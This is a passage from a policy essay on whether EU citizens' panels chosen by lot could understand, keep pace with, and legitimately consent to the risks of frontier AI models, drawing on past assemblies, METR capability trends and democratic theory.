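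The American government can also take a model away from Europeans, even if an EU panel has approved it. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in what the Brennan Center (2026) calls a "chaotic federal ban". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and notes that it disrupted customers everywhere because the model was already in use.

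The EU has backed an initiative by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), although Washington opposes international regulation. Such a body might tell a European panel more about models being trained abroad, but monitoring alone would not give anyone the power to stop them.

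## Could a panel master the subject and keep pace with it?

A panel with legal power over a frontier model would still have to understand the evidence and decide before the model was out of date. The panels of 2021–2022 had too many subjects to study any of them closely. Since then, several organisers have asked randomly chosen people to study a single unfamiliar technology. The most detailed accounts are the European Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), and *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) from the AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

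| | EU panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 127 to 139 per session | 60 | 40 |
| Time | Three weekends, about 39 hours | Three weekends (six days) | Two weekends (four days) |
| Question | What should guide "desirable and fair" virtual worlds? | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should leaders focus on? | What do citizens expect and fear from AI, and what should be done? |
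| Output | 8 principles, 23 recommendations | 9 key messages | 20 proposals |
| Change in knowledge | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Change in opinion | Not reported | Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 | More favourable view of AI |

None of the three accounts includes a test of what members learned, although James Fishkin's deliberative polls usually include one. The evidence about members' knowledge therefore comes from what they wrote and what observers saw.

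### The Commission's panel on virtual worlds

Virtual worlds are three-dimensional online environments where people can meet, work, shop or play, and "metaverse" usually means a network of them. Members tried the technology at an exhibition and spent their second weekend inside a virtual world built for the panel. The European Commission (2023) told them in their information kit that the process was "not intended to turn you into an expert", and that they would gain basic knowledge and make recommendations from their own values and experience.

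The agenda for the first afternoon allowed 15 minutes to introduce the subject. Over the three weekends, members sent in more than 150 written questions. Experts answered 30 of them in writing before the second weekend and dealt with the rest in person.

Petit and Oleart observed both this panel and the Belgian one, and found that experts' answers came too late (*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, 2026). Experts first took questions at the end of the opening weekend, after the groups had drawn up their visions of the future, and shared the stage with an improvised comedy act. In the last working-group session, a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

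The two researchers also object to how the organisers framed the subject. Renault's director of "industrial metaverse" spoke as an expert, and members watched the company's promotional film without a warning that it was one-sided. The guiding question was how to make virtual worlds desirable and fair, so members had no room to ask whether Europe should develop them at all. A panel on AI would have the same problem if its members could choose a model's safeguards but could not say the company should keep it off the market.

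Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that the institutions used citizens to make existing policy look popular. They weaken their case by saying that only one recommendation mentioned binding legislation, which understates how willing the members were to regulate. In Recommendation 7, the members asked for new regulations that would force companies to show clearly what data they collect. Recommendation 1 would have kept metaverse services out of the European market if they came from countries that ignored EU labour law.

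The European Commission published its strategy, *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds*, on 11 July 2023, 79 days after the panel finished. The Commission promised to promote the panel's eight principles and announced a "toolbox" to help people manage their identities, data and property in virtual worlds. It presented the toolbox as a response to the panel's recommendations.

An accompanying European Commission staff paper lists five of the 23 recommendations as addressed by the strategy's actions, and a sixth as covered by a separate proposal on digital identity. One of the five was a call for EU funding, for which members had given no reasons. Another was that the EU should be a pioneer in virtual worlds, but a month before the panel ended, national leaders had already called for Europe to stay at the forefront.

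The European Commission's *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* lists later follow-up to the panel's recommendations, some of it much weaker than members wanted. They had recommended an international police body for virtual worlds, but the follow-up listed is an observatory at Europol, the EU's police agency. Recommendation 7 called for compulsory data rules, and the follow-up is a research project that is writing guidance and a code of conduct. The panel did influence the strategy, most clearly through the toolbox and the principles, but neither put a new obligation on companies.

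### What happened when citizens discussed AI

The Belgian organisers chose not to explain how AI works, because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological" and worried that technical details would soon be out of date. Members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields such as health and defence, and then chose their own themes.

Their opinions changed considerably. Besides the rise in trust, worry about AI fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The last result is odd, because the members warned in their own text of lost pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions.

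The organisers credit the panel with these changes, but the choice of speakers may have contributed. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers thought members were too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the speakers for the last one to "re-balance" this. The more than 40 experts included no one from trade unions or digital rights groups, while the oversight committee had a member from Microsoft.

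The Swiss assembly spent more time on the technology. On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Members questioned experts again on the second day and wrote their proposals on the last two. Of the 40 members, 39 completed a survey at the end and on average reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

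They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Yet the host was an AI research centre, and one of the proposals called for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example. This need not mean that anyone steered them, since in a survey the organisers ran beforehand, 57 per cent of 734 respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent who trusted technology companies.

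In both countries, people who work with AI did much of the teaching, and members became more favourable to it. The results don't show whether members were reassured by what they learned or by who taught them. Organisers could find out by letting AI's critics choose the speakers for a second group, and testing both groups' knowledge before and after.

Two assemblies in 2026 took up more familiar questions about AI. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 29 residents spent about 40 hours discussing how their county administration should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* describes the other assembly, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where 78 people met on eight days between April and June. Most people have dealt with a public office and can imagine a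 chatbot answering their questions there, but few have experience that would help them judge whether a model could design a dangerous virus.

### Questions of value and questions of fact

The assemblies are fairly good evidence that citizens can, at least in general terms, handle questions of value such as how much risk to accept for a benefit.

The Belgian members, for example, thought that AI might make medical diagnoses more objective, but wanted a doctor to make the final decision because a person can be held accountable. In defence, they would accept a machine's decision if humans controlled the data that went into it. The virtual worlds panel recognised that a complete ban on using personal data would harm European companies, and asked for clear consent instead. These judgements are coherent and no expert could have settled them, though reasonable people could disagree with any of them.

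The members were less reliable on facts. The Belgian text describes AI systems as "rational and insensitive to emotions" and suggests that they might therefore choose to stay out of a conflict. It gives no evidence for this. How a system behaves in a war game or a real war depends on its training and instructions. The members still approved the final text, which included this claim, almost unanimously.

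Some members recognized the limits of their knowledge. One Belgian abstained on the section about human control because he felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate. Others doubted that the panel knew enough to include a section on the economy.

Juries are the best argument for trusting citizens to judge facts, since jurors in common-law countries often have to choose between expert witnesses who disagree. But in a trial, lawyers for each side challenge the other's evidence, a judge can exclude unreliable testimony, and the jury deals with a single case. None of the assemblies on technology worked like this. A panel that heard a developer's experts and independent critics question each other might judge facts better than the Belgian panel did, though nobody has tried this with a frontier model.

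Dividing the work between citizens and experts sounds easy. Suppose a panel sets $L$, the highest acceptable yearly probability that a model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Experts estimate the probability for a particular model as $\hat{p}$, and they add a safety margin $m$ because the estimate may be wrong. The model passes if

$$\hat{p} + m \le L.$$

If the panel's limit is 1 in 1,000 and the experts' best estimate is 1 in 2,000, the model passes if no safety margin is required. But if the experts think the true figure could be as high as 1 in 200, the model fails under a margin large enough to cover that possibility. Estimating the risk is a factual question, but deciding how much to allow for error is a value judgment, so citizens should make that decision as well. Otherwise the experts will make it for them, perhaps without noticing.

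No assembly has yet tried to set a limit as precise as this. The Swiss members wanted to restrict AI's power to make decisions by itself, summing this up as "AI, good servant, bad master". An evaluator could not apply that principle to a model without making many further judgements. Citizens have shown they can say what matters to them, but not yet that they can turn it into a limit experts could use.

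### How quickly a panel can answer

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026 METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. After $t$ months it will have grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

The table below applies this rate to the timetables of real panels to show how far AI would advance during each one if it took place now.

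| Panel | First to last session | Growth in time horizon | Recruitment to last session | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference Panel 2, 2021 | 79 days | 1.6 times | About 7 months | About 4 times |
| Virtual worlds, 2023 | 58 days | 1.4 times | – | – |
| Belgian AI panel, 2024 | 57 days | 1.4 times | 103 days | 1.9 times |
| Swiss AI assembly, 2025 | 15 days | 1.1 times | – | – |
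| Democratic resilience, 2026 | 65 days | 1.5 times | 184 days | 3.2 times |

METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If recruiters had started looking for panel members on the day such a model came out, and the panel had kept to the 2026 timetable, the best models would have been able to manage tasks of about 86 hours by the time the panel reported.

Frequent model releases would be just as difficult for a panel. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in use by June, and the company released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out while the panel on democratic resilience was meeting. If that panel had been examining their predecessors, its advice would have concerned models that were no longer the most capable.

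These comparisons exaggerate the difficulty in some ways. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can work for twice as long on a program is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Models can also stay in use for a long time, so a late judgement may still be useful. And if models needed approval, companies would have to wait for it, which would slow releases.

Landemore (2026) wants to slow frontier AI, and argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, independent of laboratories and governments, could do it. A panel limited to the EU could delay a release in Europe, but companies elsewhere would go on training the next model.

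Members of the virtual worlds panel spent 39 hours deliberating, which would fit into one working week. Most of the delay comes from recruiting members and from waiting between weekend sessions, because members have jobs and families. Organisers could ask for a full week, as courts do with jurors, but members would have less time to think and experts would have less time to prepare answers. A panel could probably report within a month if its members were recruited in advance, but not if recruitment had yet to start.

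### Three ways to save time

One answer is a standing panel. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The Commission instead selects entirely new people for each panel.

Suppose a standing EU panel had 150 members who each served for a year, with 50 joining every four months. At any time, 100 of them would have served at least four months. They would know the basic terms, remember earlier models and recognise a company's usual arguments. When a new model arrived, the panel could start reviewing it the same week.

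However, companies would also have a year to get to know the members. If the panel needed a 70 per cent majority to hold back a model, 46 of the 150 members could block that decision. A developer might invite members to conferences, pay for favourable research or hint at future jobs. Rules against gifts and a public register of meetings would help, but less against approaches made through friends or social media. Keeping members' names secret would make lobbying harder, though probably not for the whole year, and the public would not know who had decided.

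A year's service would also put more people off. Only about 4.5 per cent of those contacted agreed to join the virtual worlds panel, which took three weekends. Good support can keep members once they have joined. The Belgian organisers paid each person €320, arranged child care and lost only three of their 60 members. But people who serve for a year on a panel about AI become less like the public they were chosen to represent, partly because they know much more about the subject.

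A threshold-setting panel doesn't have to rush, because it works before any particular model is ready. Its members decide which risks are unacceptable and how cautious evaluators should be, and experts then apply those limits to each model. This suits what citizens have done well so far, and fits the view in *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* that citizens should state how much risk society will accept. Companies would gain little by lobbying members after the panel had finished, so they would lobby the experts instead.

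The experts are this design's weak point. If citizens say that no model should give a beginner "real help" in making a poison, an evaluator has to decide who counts as a beginner, what counts as real help and how to test for it. A lenient evaluator could pass almost any model without openly breaking the limit. The citizens might never find out, because the test results could contain company secrets or dangerous instructions.

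The panel could reduce this problem by working through invented cases with the experts before it finished. Members would say whether each imaginary model should pass, and the evaluators would have to explain any real decision that was inconsistent with those judgments. A later panel could check a sample of decisions, with a few members allowed to see the confidential evidence.

The limits would also need regular review. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year. A limit on harm, such as the one about poison, would last longer than a limit on computing power, but neither would cover a danger nobody had thought of.

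A reserve panel would meet only when a model crossed a limit, or when the experts could not agree whether it had. Recruiters would choose and train the members in advance, then call them at short notice. Most models would never reach them, so they could give a difficult case their full attention. Companies would also find it harder to lobby people who might never be called, particularly if the organisers drew the final members by lot on the day.

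Many of the reservists would be unable to come. If only one in three could travel within a week, the organisers would need 450 trained people to fill 150 seats. Those who came would more often be retired, unemployed or free of caring duties than those who didn't. The reservists' training would also go out of date, so they would need refresher courses even in years when nobody called them.

Confidential evidence would be an even bigger problem. If a model crosses a limit, its test results are likely to be too dangerous to publish. Security checks on hundreds of people from 27 countries would take months and would exclude some of them for reasons unrelated to their judgement. Without the checks, members would have to rely on a summary written by the evaluators or the company. A few members with clearance could compare the summary with the full results, but the others would have to trust them.

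Somebody must also decide when to call the reserve panel. If the AI Office has that power, it can avoid an unwelcome answer by finding that a model is just below the limit. An automatic trigger, such as a formal objection from any evaluator, would be safer, though members might be called up too often. In either case, the reserve panel needs an existing limit, so it could add to a threshold-setting panel but not replace one.

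## On whose behalf could an EU-wide panel consent to AI risks?

Even a panel that understood the evidence and answered in time would be accepting a risk mainly for other people. A patient can accept the risk of an operation on their own body, but 150 people in Brussels would need authority from somewhere to accept a risk for 450 million others. Elected politicians regularly accept risks for other people, including those who voted against them. They can point to an election in which those people had a vote, and to another one coming. A panel drawn by lot would need a different justification, and would owe it to EU residents who were not drawn, countries whose panel members were outvoted, and everybody outside the Union.

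### EU residents who were not drawn

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks no such justification exists. She accepts panels that inform the public, but argues that if a panel makes binding decisions, everyone else has to defer to it blindly. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) distinguishes three kinds of blind deference. Deference is informationally blind when people know nothing about the subject. It is reflectively blind when they have no reason at all to trust the decision-maker. It is politically blind when they have no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what they would have chosen with the same information.

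Lafont objects to deference only when people cannot tell whether those they defer to share their political values. Someone who knows nothing about virology can sensibly follow the advice of a party or charity because it shares their values. They do not have that reason to follow a panel drawn by lot, because its members hold as wide a range of views as the public. A woman in Porto who would never accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of a catastrophe cannot know in advance whether most of the panel will agree with her.

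Supporters of binding panels often reply that the members are people like us. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, calls this resemblance the "mirror" and contrasts it with the "filter", the learning and discussion that improve members' judgement. A good sample mirrors public opinion when it first meets. There is little point in holding a panel unless deliberation changes members' minds, but once it does, the sample no longer mirrors the public. Supporters can therefore say that the panel's decision is better than the public's or that it is the public's own, but not both.

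Fishkin's standard, what the public would decide if everyone could deliberate, is meant to combine the two. Lafont answers that the actual public, which has not heard the evidence, has to live with the decision.

Referendums held after citizens' assemblies give some idea of how far an assembly's views can differ from the public's. In Ireland, 64 per cent of assembly members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66 per cent of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018, though the two questions were different. In the Canadian province of Ontario, an assembly recommended a new voting system in 2007 by 94 votes to 8, but only 37 per cent of voters supported it. If the assembly's decision had been final, it would have imposed a system that most voters rejected.

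#### Landemore's defence of the lot

In *Open Democracy*, Hélène Landemore argues that elections give power to an unusual minority, whereas a lottery gives every citizen the same chance of holding it. She also argues that representatives do not have to be elected. Jane Mansbridge points out in her introduction to a symposium on the book that the Athenians thought the same. They drew their Council of 500 and their large courts by lot, and saw both as acting on behalf of the whole city.

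Landemore wants an assembly that is open to people who are not members. Joshua Cohen, another contributor to the symposium, describes it as a body that citizens can ask to take up an issue, with a permanent online forum and referendums on central questions. A panel that ruled on AI models behind closed doors, partly on confidential evidence, would have few of these features, so her defence of choosing members by lot would only partly apply to it.

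The classicist Daniela Cammack, another contributor to the symposium, accepts that people drawn by lot can represent a city, but notes that Athens also held mass meetings where any citizen could vote. She argues that if everyone who wants to take part in a decision can, it is reasonable to infer that those who stay away are content to let others decide. A European who badly wants to stop an AI model can vote in an election or join a protest, but can join a panel only if a recruiter happens to call.

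In *The Two European Demoi*, Bauböck argues that an equal chance also means less when the chance is tiny. He was responding to a proposal by the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis for a permanent European citizens' assembly. According to Schmid, in *Enlarged Complementarity*, it would have 300 members, a third of them replaced every six months. That makes 200 new members a year, or 12,000 over 60 years. In a population of 450 million, a person's chance of ever serving would be about 1 in 37,500, too small for Europeans to expect to take turns at governing as Athenians could.

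#### Can other institutions make deference less blind?

Cohen observes that all of Landemore's modern examples, such as the assemblies in France and Iceland, worked with the authorisation of elected institutions. This suggests a more modest defence, that Parliament and the Council could give a panel a limited power by law and take it away if the panel used it badly.

Lafont replies that people who freely choose to defer are still deferring blindly, and that citizens who authorised a dictator would not live in a democracy just because they could dismiss him later. The comparison is harsh for a panel with one narrow power, but she is right that authorising a body is different from having a say in its decisions.

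She does accept some unelected power. She defends constitutional courts, which can overrule elected politicians, because people can bring cases and judges have to give reasons, which the losing side can use to reopen the debate. She objects to giving panels decisions only when those decisions bypass the public. A panel would come closer to what she defends in courts if it published its reasons and people outside it could demand a review.

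Another answer is to pair the panel with an elected body. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a reply to Lafont on the pro-sortition website *Equality by Lot*, argues that the public could examine measures passed by a chamber drawn by lot when they reached an elected chamber. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, ask which of the two would win a dispute. The assembly is only advisory if the elected chamber wins, but if the assembly wins, a few randomly chosen people overrule the representatives of everyone else.

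This is a problem for a panel with a final vote, but much less so for one that can only delay. The British House of Lords, which is also unelected, can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. A panel with a 60-day delaying veto over AI models would have real power during that time, and the public could press the elected institutions before they decided. The Commission, which could lift the delay, is not directly elected, but the European Parliament approves its members and can dismiss them all.

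The case for a panel also depends on what it would replace. At present, an AI company sets its own limits on the risk it will accept, and most Europeans have even less reason to expect the company's choice to match their own. Lafont treats political blindness as all or nothing, so the company and the panel would both fail her test. But they can still be compared by how likely they are to care about the public's safety, and a panel whose members had no shares in the company would probably care more.

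#### Did the panels bypass organised groups?

In *The political construction of the 'citizen turn' in the EU* (2023), the political scientist Alvaro Oleart argues that the Conference went directly to individual citizens and sidelined the parties, trade unions and campaign groups that normally organise political conflict. He calls the result "democracy without politics". He observed Panels 2 and 4 and the Plenary, and interviewed members, organisers and politicians.

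According to Oleart, panel members heard from supposedly neutral experts and not from parties with opposing plans. They seldom had to say which social groups should gain and which should lose, so their recommendations read like a wish list. He also thinks that a factory worker or a refugee, without a banker's money and contacts, has little influence on the EU alone and needs a union or a movement. In his view, the Conference replaced unions and parties with another set of go-betweens, the consultancies that ran the panels. European Democracy Hub's *Mass politics and collective actors in EU democratic innovation* extends the criticism to the Commission's later panels.

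The charge is fair for the panels but too strong for the Conference as a whole. Employers, unions and civil society also had seats in the Plenary, although politicians dominated it and the leadership at first invited only a few civil society groups. Oleart himself admits that many Brussels-based groups have become professional lobbies with weak links to the public. More seats for organised groups would not automatically have brought in factory workers.

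Oleart's argument is awkward for AI because the best-organised groups would include the developers, and one of the main reasons for choosing members by lot is to keep lobbyists away from them. But a panel can hear organised interests without giving them votes. Trade unions, patients' associations, the developer and its critics could question each other in front of the members, which would also force members to confront the trade-offs they mostly avoided in 2021. Oleart accepts that assemblies could be designed to include such groups.

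Lafont and Urbinati would go further and give the wider public a task. They think most Europeans ignored the Conference's panels because the panels gave them nothing to do. Under their plan, civil society groups would collect signatures for a proposal, and an assembly would examine and improve it. Parliament would then have to debate the proposal, or voters would decide on it in a referendum. A campaign could, for example, propose a limit on how much help an AI model may give to someone building a weapon. This process would take too long for a ruling on one model, but it could work for setting general limits. Lafont thinks panels are particularly useful for new or uncertain issues, where most people have yet to form an opinion.

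#### Would the public accept a binding decision?

Three surveys suggest that many people like the idea of such panels, but that their support depends on how much power the panel has and on what it decides.

The political scientists James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien asked people whether they would accept the outcome of a citizens' assembly. In Lafont's account, respondents were more willing to accept it if they saw the members as like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for whether they liked the outcome. They also wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing side. But the survey described an advisory assembly, so it cannot show that the same people would obey a binding decision.

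In an experiment, Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger showed about 2,000 people in Germany descriptions of invented citizens' forums. The forums' features varied at random, so the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately. Respondents generally preferred forums that advised politicians to forums that made the decision. Their preferences also depended heavily on whether a forum's result matched their own opinion.

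Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in 15 western European countries. Support for citizens' assemblies was strongest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a dislike of political elites. It also depended partly on whether people expected an assembly to reach the result they wanted.

The last finding suggests that a panel might not settle an argument about AI, because people who like panels in general may change their minds when one blocks a product they use or permits one they fear. The surveys also covered assemblies in general or in the respondents' own country, whereas an EU panel would consist mostly of people from other countries who spoke other languages. Lafont adds that no survey can show whether a panel ought to have power, since people can accept an unfair procedure or reject a fair one. The surveys still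 matter to a regulator, because a decision the public does not accept is hard to enforce.

### Countries that lose the vote

Nationality makes the problem harder. Panel 3's first session included about five Poles, from a country of 38 million people. If that panel had approved an AI model and all the Poles had voted against it, it would be unclear in what sense Poland had agreed.

Governments already accept being outvoted in the Council, under treaties that every member state ratified. Their ministers can give way on one law in return for help with another, and can explain themselves to voters at home. Panel members have no mandate from their governments, and the panel disbands after its third weekend, so an outvoted country gets no concession in return.

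Member states do not always comply even with the Council's decisions. In September 2015 it voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, against the votes of Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Czechia, Hungary and Poland had broken EU law by failing to carry it out, but by then the scheme had ended. Governments that defied a Council vote would be unlikely to show more respect for the vote of a panel chosen by lot.

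There is also a case for ignoring nationality. Members of a European panel take part as citizens of the Union, much like members of the European Parliament, where a majority can outvote all the Maltese members. Small countries accept this partly because most laws also need the Council's agreement, a protection they would lack if a panel had no equivalent of the Council.

#### Double majorities, opt-outs and vetoes

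Suppose a panel of 200 has to decide whether a company may release a model, and approval requires 70 per cent of the votes. Seats are divided among countries as they were in 2021, so the five largest countries have 103 members and the other 22 have 97. Members from the five largest countries vote 95 to 8 in favour. Members from the other 22 vote 50 to 47 in favour, with majorities in favour in eight countries and against in 14.

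Of the panel's members, 145 (72.5 per cent) are in favour and 55 are against, but a majority of members supports the release in only 13 of the 27 countries. A double majority like the Council's would need at least 15 countries with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The 13 countries include the five largest, which have about 66 per cent of the population, so the approval meets the population requirement but is two countries short.

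| Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent of members | Approval | Most countries' members can be against it |
| Double majority inside the panel | Refusal | A few people decide how a small country counts |
| National opt-outs | Approval, except in countries that opt out | A model can cross borders |
| A veto for every country | Refusal if one country objects | One country can decide for 27 |

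The double majority looks like a good compromise, but the numbers inside a panel are too small for it. Imagine a country where 60 per cent of people oppose the release and five people, drawn completely at random, sit on the panel. The probability that at least three of the five support it is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.4)^k(0.6)^{5-k} \approx 0.32.$$

Most of the country's members would therefore disagree with the majority of its people about one time in three. Most of Germany's 27 members would still do so about 14 per cent of the time. Refusals to take part would add further errors.

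Vetoes meant to protect small countries are even more sensitive to luck, because one country's unusual group can decide the outcome. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in every country support the release, and that each of 22 countries has five members who can block it by majority. Each group has a 16 per cent chance of blocking the release against the wishes of its country's majority. The chance that at least one of the 22 does so is 1 − 0.837²², or about 98 per cent.

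Any test of each country's consent should therefore rest on more than a handful of panel members. Governments could vote in the Council after hearing the panel, or each country could hold its own panel of 150 people and cast one vote. A Council vote is cheaper and fits the treaties, while national panels would mean recruiting 4,050 people in total.

A national opt-out would not protect a country from a cyberattack or an epidemic, but it could keep a model out of public services such as schools, courts and hospitals, even if neighbouring countries used it.

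The effect of these rules also depends on the question the panel is asked. A double majority makes it harder to release a model if release requires approval, but harder to delay one if models go on sale unless the panel delays them. A country that wanted caution would support the double majority in the first case and oppose it in the second.

#### When most people refuse to join

In six countries, at most 1 per cent of the people recruiters contacted for the Conference agreed to take part. It would be wrong to count the others as having consented or objected.

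Low participation does not normally release a country from its obligations. EU laws still apply in Croatia, although only about 21 per cent of its voters took part in the 2024 European election. But every Croatian voter could have voted. Most people are never invited to a panel, so their absence cannot show that they were content to leave the decision to others. A panel with binding power would at least need a minimum number of members from each country before it could vote, and would have to recruit more people where it fell short. This would prevent any country from being nearly absent, although the people who accepted an invitation might still be atypical.

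### People outside the EU

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains why national borders can seem arbitrary. If a factory in one country poisons a river, people downstream in another country have at least as much at stake as the factory's neighbours. An AI model released in Europe could likewise harm people in Nigeria or Peru who had no part in the decision to release it.

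The main difficulty with the principle is that it may give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that somebody has to choose the voters before anyone can know what the decision will be, and therefore whom it will affect. The only safe solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Even a European law on food waste could change the demand for grain, and therefore the price of bread in Egypt.

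Lafont therefore keeps the all-affected principle separate from the question of who should make laws. In her view, justice requires people to regulate their effects on everyone they cannot avoid affecting, while democracy requires that those who have to obey a law can see themselves as its authors (the all-subjected principle). She also worries that the all-affected principle could exclude people, because foreigners should be able to object when another country persecutes a minority, even if the persecution does not affect them.

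Bauböck reaches a similar division, in which citizens authorise legislation through elections, everyone living under the law can challenge it, and deliberation must take account of outsiders whose interests the law would severely affect. He would add non-EU citizens living in the Union to a citizens' assembly, and invite people who could speak for severely affected outsiders and for future generations. For a panel on AI, a public health official from Bangladesh could describe what an engineered epidemic would do where hospitals are short of beds.

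Bauböck leaves open how many such people there should be and whether they should vote. Whoever picks them would have considerable influence, as the organisers do when they pick experts. But the plan is practical, unlike a vote for all humanity, and it does not require the EU to pretend that its panel represents the world.

His test of severe effects works well for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that performs badly in Bengali, but it excludes far fewer people when the harm is catastrophic. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, everyone alive might be severely affected.

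#### How much of humanity would a panel cover?

The world has about 8.2 billion people, Germany about 84 million and the EU about 450 million, so the shares are

$$\frac{84}{8{,}200} \approx 1.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{450}{8{,}200} \approx 5.5\%.$$

A panel for the whole EU would cover more than five times as many people as a German one, but would still leave out about 94.5 per cent of humanity. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed people at the same rate everywhere, about the same share of its victims would live outside the EU. Even if everyone in the EU had agreed to take the risk, the panel would not represent most of the people exposed to it.

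#### Accepting a risk and refusing to host it

The EU may still have good grounds for refusing to approve frontier AI. In 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They did not need Czech permission to refuse a risk in their own country. In 2000 Czechia started up a nuclear power station at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border, despite Austrian protests. Czechs could decide that they wanted the electricity, but they could not consent to the risk of an accident on behalf of Austrians.

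An EU panel would be in a similar position. It could help decide that Europeans did not want a model sold or trained in the EU, since that requires authority only over what happens there. To say that a dangerous model is acceptable for the world, the panel would need authority from people who never took part.

People outside the EU have a stronger claim to be heard when the EU would be the source of the danger than when it would be one more market for an existing model. If an American model is already on sale in 100 countries, selling it in France as well adds little to the danger in Brazil. But if a French company publishes the weights of a dangerous new model, anyone in the world can copy them, so European approval would expose Brazilians to a risk they would not otherwise face. Approval to train a model in Europe could do the same if somebody stole the model or the developer lost control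 of it.

Refusal can also harm people elsewhere. A model that Europe blocked might have helped researchers find a malaria drug, or a cautious European company might lose its lead to a reckless one abroad. The EU would owe it to outsiders to assess these harms honestly, but it would not have to give every outsider a veto, just as Austria did not have to give one to foreigners who might have bought its electricity.

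Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because one person could block any technology. Some group has to decide for others, and the practical choice is how large that group should be and what powers it should have.

### National, regional and global panels

A national panel is the easiest to organise. Its members usually share a language, a parliament can act on their advice, and voters can punish that parliament if they dislike the result. But even a German panel would represent only 1 per cent of the people at risk. The United States has just over 4 per cent of the world's population, but a panel there would have more influence on AI than a European one because most of the leading developers are American.

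At the other extreme, the Global Assembly of 2021 tried to represent everyone in the world. Its organisers drew 100 places at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations then recruited a few people in each place, and a lottery chose one of them. The members met online over about eleven weeks. If seats were allocated by population, Germany would have one of the 100 and the whole EU five or six. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

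The Global Assembly showed that a worldwide citizens' panel can meet and agree on a text. Because its members came from around the world, it had a stronger moral claim to speak for humanity than any European panel could have, but governments were free to ignore it.

#### Building upwards from smaller assemblies

*Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting assemblies at different levels by having existing ones form a "parent", whose members all come from the "child" assemblies below it. National assemblies could form a European one, which could join others to form a global one. Organisers would recruit people only at the lowest level, which would save much of the cost.

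The seats in the parent assembly are proportional to population. Suppose that every assembly has $n$ members, a country has $N_c$ people and the EU has $N$. The country expects $nN_c/N$ seats in the European assembly, and a lottery among its $n$ national members fills them. Each resident's chance of reaching the European assembly is then

$$\frac{n}{N_c}\times\frac{nN_c/N}{n}=\frac{n}{N}.$$

The size of the country cancels out, so a German and a Maltese have the same chance of being selected. But in 2021, a Maltese citizen was more than ten times as likely to be selected as a German.

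Giving everyone an equal chance of selection could leave small countries without a member. On a 150-seat panel, Germany would get 27 or 28 seats, depending on random rounding. Malta would be entitled to slightly less than a fifth of a seat, so it would have no member about four times out of five. In a global assembly of 150, the EU would get eight or nine seats. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their selection methods can combine equal individual chances with fair shares for child assemblies, but whether Malta would accept the arrangement is a political question.

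The model also has practical problems. It gives equal chances only to people who have signed up, not to everyone who lives in a place. A member of the global assembly would also have served at the national and European levels. If each level took three weekends, that person would have given up nine, and people willing to do that would be even less typical than those who accept one invitation. The mathematics also gives a global parent assembly no authority, so it would still need governments to act on its decisions.

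| | Share of humanity | Authority | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| German panel | 1% | A national parliament can act on its advice | Proven |
| EU panel | 5.5% | EU law can act on its advice in 27 countries | Proven for advice |
| Federated assemblies | Up to 100% | Only what governments at each level give them | Untested for AI |
| Global Assembly | 100% in principle | None over governments | Proven once, with 100 people |

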